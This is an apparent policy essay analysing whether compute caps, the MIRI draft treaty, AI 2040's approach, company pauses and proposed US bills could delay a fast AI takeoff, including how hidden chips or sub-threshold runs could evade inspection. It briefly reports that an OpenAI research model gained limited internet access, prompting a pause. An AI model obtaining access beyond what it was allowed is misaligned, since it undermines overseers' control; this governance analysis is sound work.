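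It is less clear whether Claude needed new concepts. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's Noam Brown said as recently as the summer that the company's model wasn't creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. In September the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios that Claude could do interesting research beyond solving the problems people gave it.

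Byrnes also suggested that a proof might turn out to be short and elegant, as he expects the core of intelligence to be. The first version of the proof had 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler, but he was astounded by how much mathematics it used. So far it isn't a good example of a simple idea that everyone had missed.

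Finding a learning algorithm differs from proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is an exact statement whose proof a computer can check step by step. No comparable statement exists for a brain-like algorithm, and early versions might give little sign of being on the right track. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI.

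Byrnes's assumption that a new paradigm will need little compute weakens his assumption that people will find it without AI systems, because AI systems can more easily test candidates that need less compute. A joint discovery by researchers and AI, like the Riemann proof, now seems more likely than one in which AI is a minor tool. Byrnes doesn't seem to have changed his overall view. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published two weeks after the proof, repeats his 2025 description of the danger with minor updates. He had also written in 2025 that he wasn't sure it mattered to him who found the paradigm, because his main concern was what would happen afterwards.

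Whether humans or AI systems find the algorithm affects the speed of takeoff. AI systems that found it would probably be working for a company with a large cluster, which could scale up the algorithm immediately. If 1,000 AI agents were each as productive as one researcher and could divide the work perfectly, they would finish 30 person-years of work in 11 days. Experiments that have to wait for earlier results would then limit the speed of research.

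## Can rules and company decisions lengthen the delay?

Rules could add several years to the deployment delay of a method that needs very large training runs. They would add far less if a small cluster were enough, unless governments also restricted research, which is much harder to police. The waits that AI companies introduced in 2026 last days or weeks, and Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that could lengthen them.

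### How a compute cap loses force

A developer whose method needs more compute can normally add chips or wait for bigger clusters. Under a legal cap on training compute, the only option left is to make the method more efficient. Suppose the first powerful version needs C FLOP, the cap is K, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. The wait is then

t = ln(C/K) / ln r

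If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and r is 3, a method that needs 10²⁶ FLOP is delayed by 4.2 years. One that needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is delayed by less than eight months, and one that needs under 10²⁴ FLOP isn't delayed.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The figures of 10²⁴ FLOP and threefold annual progress come from a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, reaching the same ability takes 3⁵ = 243 times less compute after five years. The last column of the table uses 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

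| Years from now | Compute for the ability that 10²⁴ FLOP gives today | Time on 16 H100s at 25% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 8 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 108 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 12 days |

Meanwhile, a training run at the cap would become as good as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is today, which is about half the compute used to train Grok 4. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe both effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training gets more efficient, more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the best available performance also rises.

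Governments could keep lowering the cap. In the draft, a technical body can propose this, and its director can make an emergency change that lasts 30 days without approval from the United States and China. But if efficiency keeps improving, home computers eventually become powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

### What the draft agreement would restrict

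Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Their proposed agreement would start with the United States and China and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval at the site, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

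The cap is low by current standards. GPT-3 and Chinchilla would have fitted under it, but Trinity Large and Kimi K2 would have exceeded it, so developers couldn't have used Muon to train a trillion-parameter model as they did. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage used roughly that much, based on the company's reported chip-hours. Manifest AI's conversion of a transformer into Brumby-14B took only about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming the usual efficiency, so the training limits alone would not stop developers from trying new designs by converting existing models.

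That is one reason the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. Steady progress would gradually weaken the cap, and a sudden advance could weaken it without warning. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer cut compute needs 7.2-fold, which is almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. They also expect paradigms other than deep learning to need far less compute, and admit that the agreement wouldn't be robust if one succeeded.

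The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with better AI chips and ways to train outside monitored sites. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited work. Under the draft, it could be extended to brain-inspired AI if that seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

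Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and auditors inside risky organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of the company researchers, but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative paradigm might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

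The United States has restricted research before. A 1946 law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, and export rules limited the spread of cryptography until 1996. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it. A ban on AI research could lengthen the delay even if some researchers broke it, because most researchers obey the law and a method spreads more slowly if they can't publish it.

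### Does a cap last longer than the threefold rate suggests?

Forethought argues that a cap on compute would lengthen the delay if most past improvements were scale-dependent, meaning that their gains grow with compute. Those gains would stop growing under a cap, so compute needs should fall more slowly than the historical trend implies. Governments would then have less reason to ban research.

The cap's useful life depends heavily on the rate.

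| Annual efficiency gain | Basis | Gain over five years | Years until 10²² FLOP gives the ability 10²⁴ gives today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Byrnes's guess for refinements to the core learning algorithm | 3.7 times | 18 |
| 1.9 times | Forethought's calculation with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 25 times | 7.2 |
| 3 times | The draft agreement | 243 times | 4.2 |
| 3.5 times | An estimate by Whitfill and colleagues | 525 times | 3.7 |

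The last column matters because the draft agreement requires no approval below 10²² FLOP. At Forethought's rate, developers would need three more years than the agreement's designers assume to reach, without telling anyone, the ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP.

This argument is good for gradual refinements but less reassuring about a new paradigm. Most of the gain in Forethought's calculation comes from the switch to transformers. A cap could hold for a long time unless another such switch occurs, in which case it could fail all at once. The cap itself would also give developers more reason to look for a new paradigm.

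### AI 2040's opposite approach

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, proposes slowing algorithmic progress rather than compute growth. The forecasting group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Forethought, the largest training runs in the scenario grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP in 2035 while governments hold back algorithmic progress. That is 4.6-fold growth a year, close to the current trend.

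In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* scenario, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI ability as fast as they think is safe, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people. The scenario allows development to continue until then because arms control agreements often collapse, and better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a dangerous system. Companies would have to publish nearly all their research, which would reduce the reward for discovering a better method first.

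Forethought thinks this approach would be less effective than its designers hope, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice. Larger runs also make a late discovery more powerful. If a method's gain grew with compute as fast as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did, it would rise about 48-fold between 10²⁶ and 10³² FLOP.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly argues that if governments suppress algorithms while building more data centers, a simple breakthrough that everyone missed would have a much bigger effect than if they had done the reverse. Byrnes's low-compute paradigm is the extreme case. A run of 10³² FLOP is five billion times the size he thinks a human-level system needs. An agreement that limited compute would leave less hardware for such a system, although the MIRI draft lets countries keep their existing chips and make more.

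### Byrnes's objection to compute rules

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that once the new paradigm is known and developed, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. If so, knowing where the giant data centers are and what code they run would help governments only slightly.

The table compares his compute estimates with the draft agreement's limits. It also includes two less efficient first versions and Greenblatt's example of an inefficient early system.

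| System | Compute (FLOP) | Under the draft's training limits | Time on 16 H100s at 25% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, a year on one gaming card | 1.0 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | 3 days |
| Byrnes, two weeks on ten H100s | 4.8 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | 2 weeks |
| Byrnes, 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | Approval and listed techniques only | 2 months |
| A first version 10 times less efficient | 2 × 10²³ | Approval and listed techniques only | 1.6 years |
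| A first version 100 times less efficient | 2 × 10²⁴ | Banned | 16 years |
| Greenblatt's early system | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | Banned | 5,000 years |

If Byrnes is right about the mature method, the cap wouldn't restrict it. Inspectors might refuse the third version because a new paradigm wouldn't be on the approved list, but a group that ignored the rules could still train it in two months on an unmonitored cluster.

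The best reply is that the first version would probably be less efficient. If it needed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its developers would have to make it 200 times as efficient before they could train it without approval. That would take 4.8 years if efficiency tripled each year and 2.3 years if it rose tenfold each year. Governments might notice the work during that time. But researchers can do much of it in small experiments, which the cap allows.

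Limits on large clusters could also slow the search for the new paradigm if AI systems do much of the searching. The draft isn't well designed for this, because it mainly controls the training of new models and lets companies keep running old ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they didn't think existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, so the draft's treatment of existing models already looks out of date.

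A third reply is to restrict the research itself, as the draft does. Byrnes thinks discussing this is a waste of time because governments are so unlikely to regulate people who play with toy models and publish the results. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers trying to replace them, who can present their work as the safer alternative. Scher and colleagues similarly warn that a ban limited to machine learning might push researchers toward new paradigms that its definitions don't cover.

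In the comments on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one critic wants security clearances for advanced AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they learn. Another commenter objects that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. A third asks what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both knew a very efficient algorithm. Either could run it secretly, so the agreement between them would depend on each being too afraid of the system to try.

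The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. Its calculations suggest that the other 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The decade estimate wouldn't hold for a method that needs little compute. If 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents bought by the end of 2025 were hidden and connected, they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under four hours. Astral Codex Ten accepts that countries couldn't verify each other's compliance once university-scale hardware could train a dangerous system.

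Byrnes's objection therefore seems right about caps on their own. A cap would help most if the first version were very inefficient and hard to improve without large experiments.

### Company waits in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

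A six-week delay in one training run may delay advances in what AI can do by about 5% to 7% of that time, or two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so researchers can spend the six weeks improving the method and start the run with a better version. Other companies also don't have to wait.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. If each generation of models takes six months and all progress stops during the wait, the 14-day wait would add 8% to that time, and the legally required wait would add 33% to 49%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working.

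These waits begin only after a company has trained a strong model. They could slow a takeoff that depends on each generation of models helping to build the next, but not a takeoff at the low end of Byrnes's range, in which a single training run goes from unimpressive to superintelligent.

OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The first review adds to the deployment delay because it comes before internal use. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

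A review can delay the use of a new method without slowing research on it. If researchers keep improving the method while its first version waits for approval, the company gets further ahead of what anyone outside the research team has tried. The same applies to Anthropic's decision to hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Such steps may be worthwhile for safety, but they make Byrnes's scenario of superintelligence before deployment slightly more likely unless the research also slows.

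### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only one would allow limits on the pace of progress.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is too late to affect most internal use. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

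A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. As Reason reported in November 2026, it would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A ban based on traits could cover a system trained on very few chips, but someone would still have to find that system. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would apply more directly to an automated search for a new paradigm.

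Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about fivefold, assuming it falls threefold a year. If Nesov's estimate of one year is right, a prototype discovered on the day the bill passed could already have reached the largest clusters.
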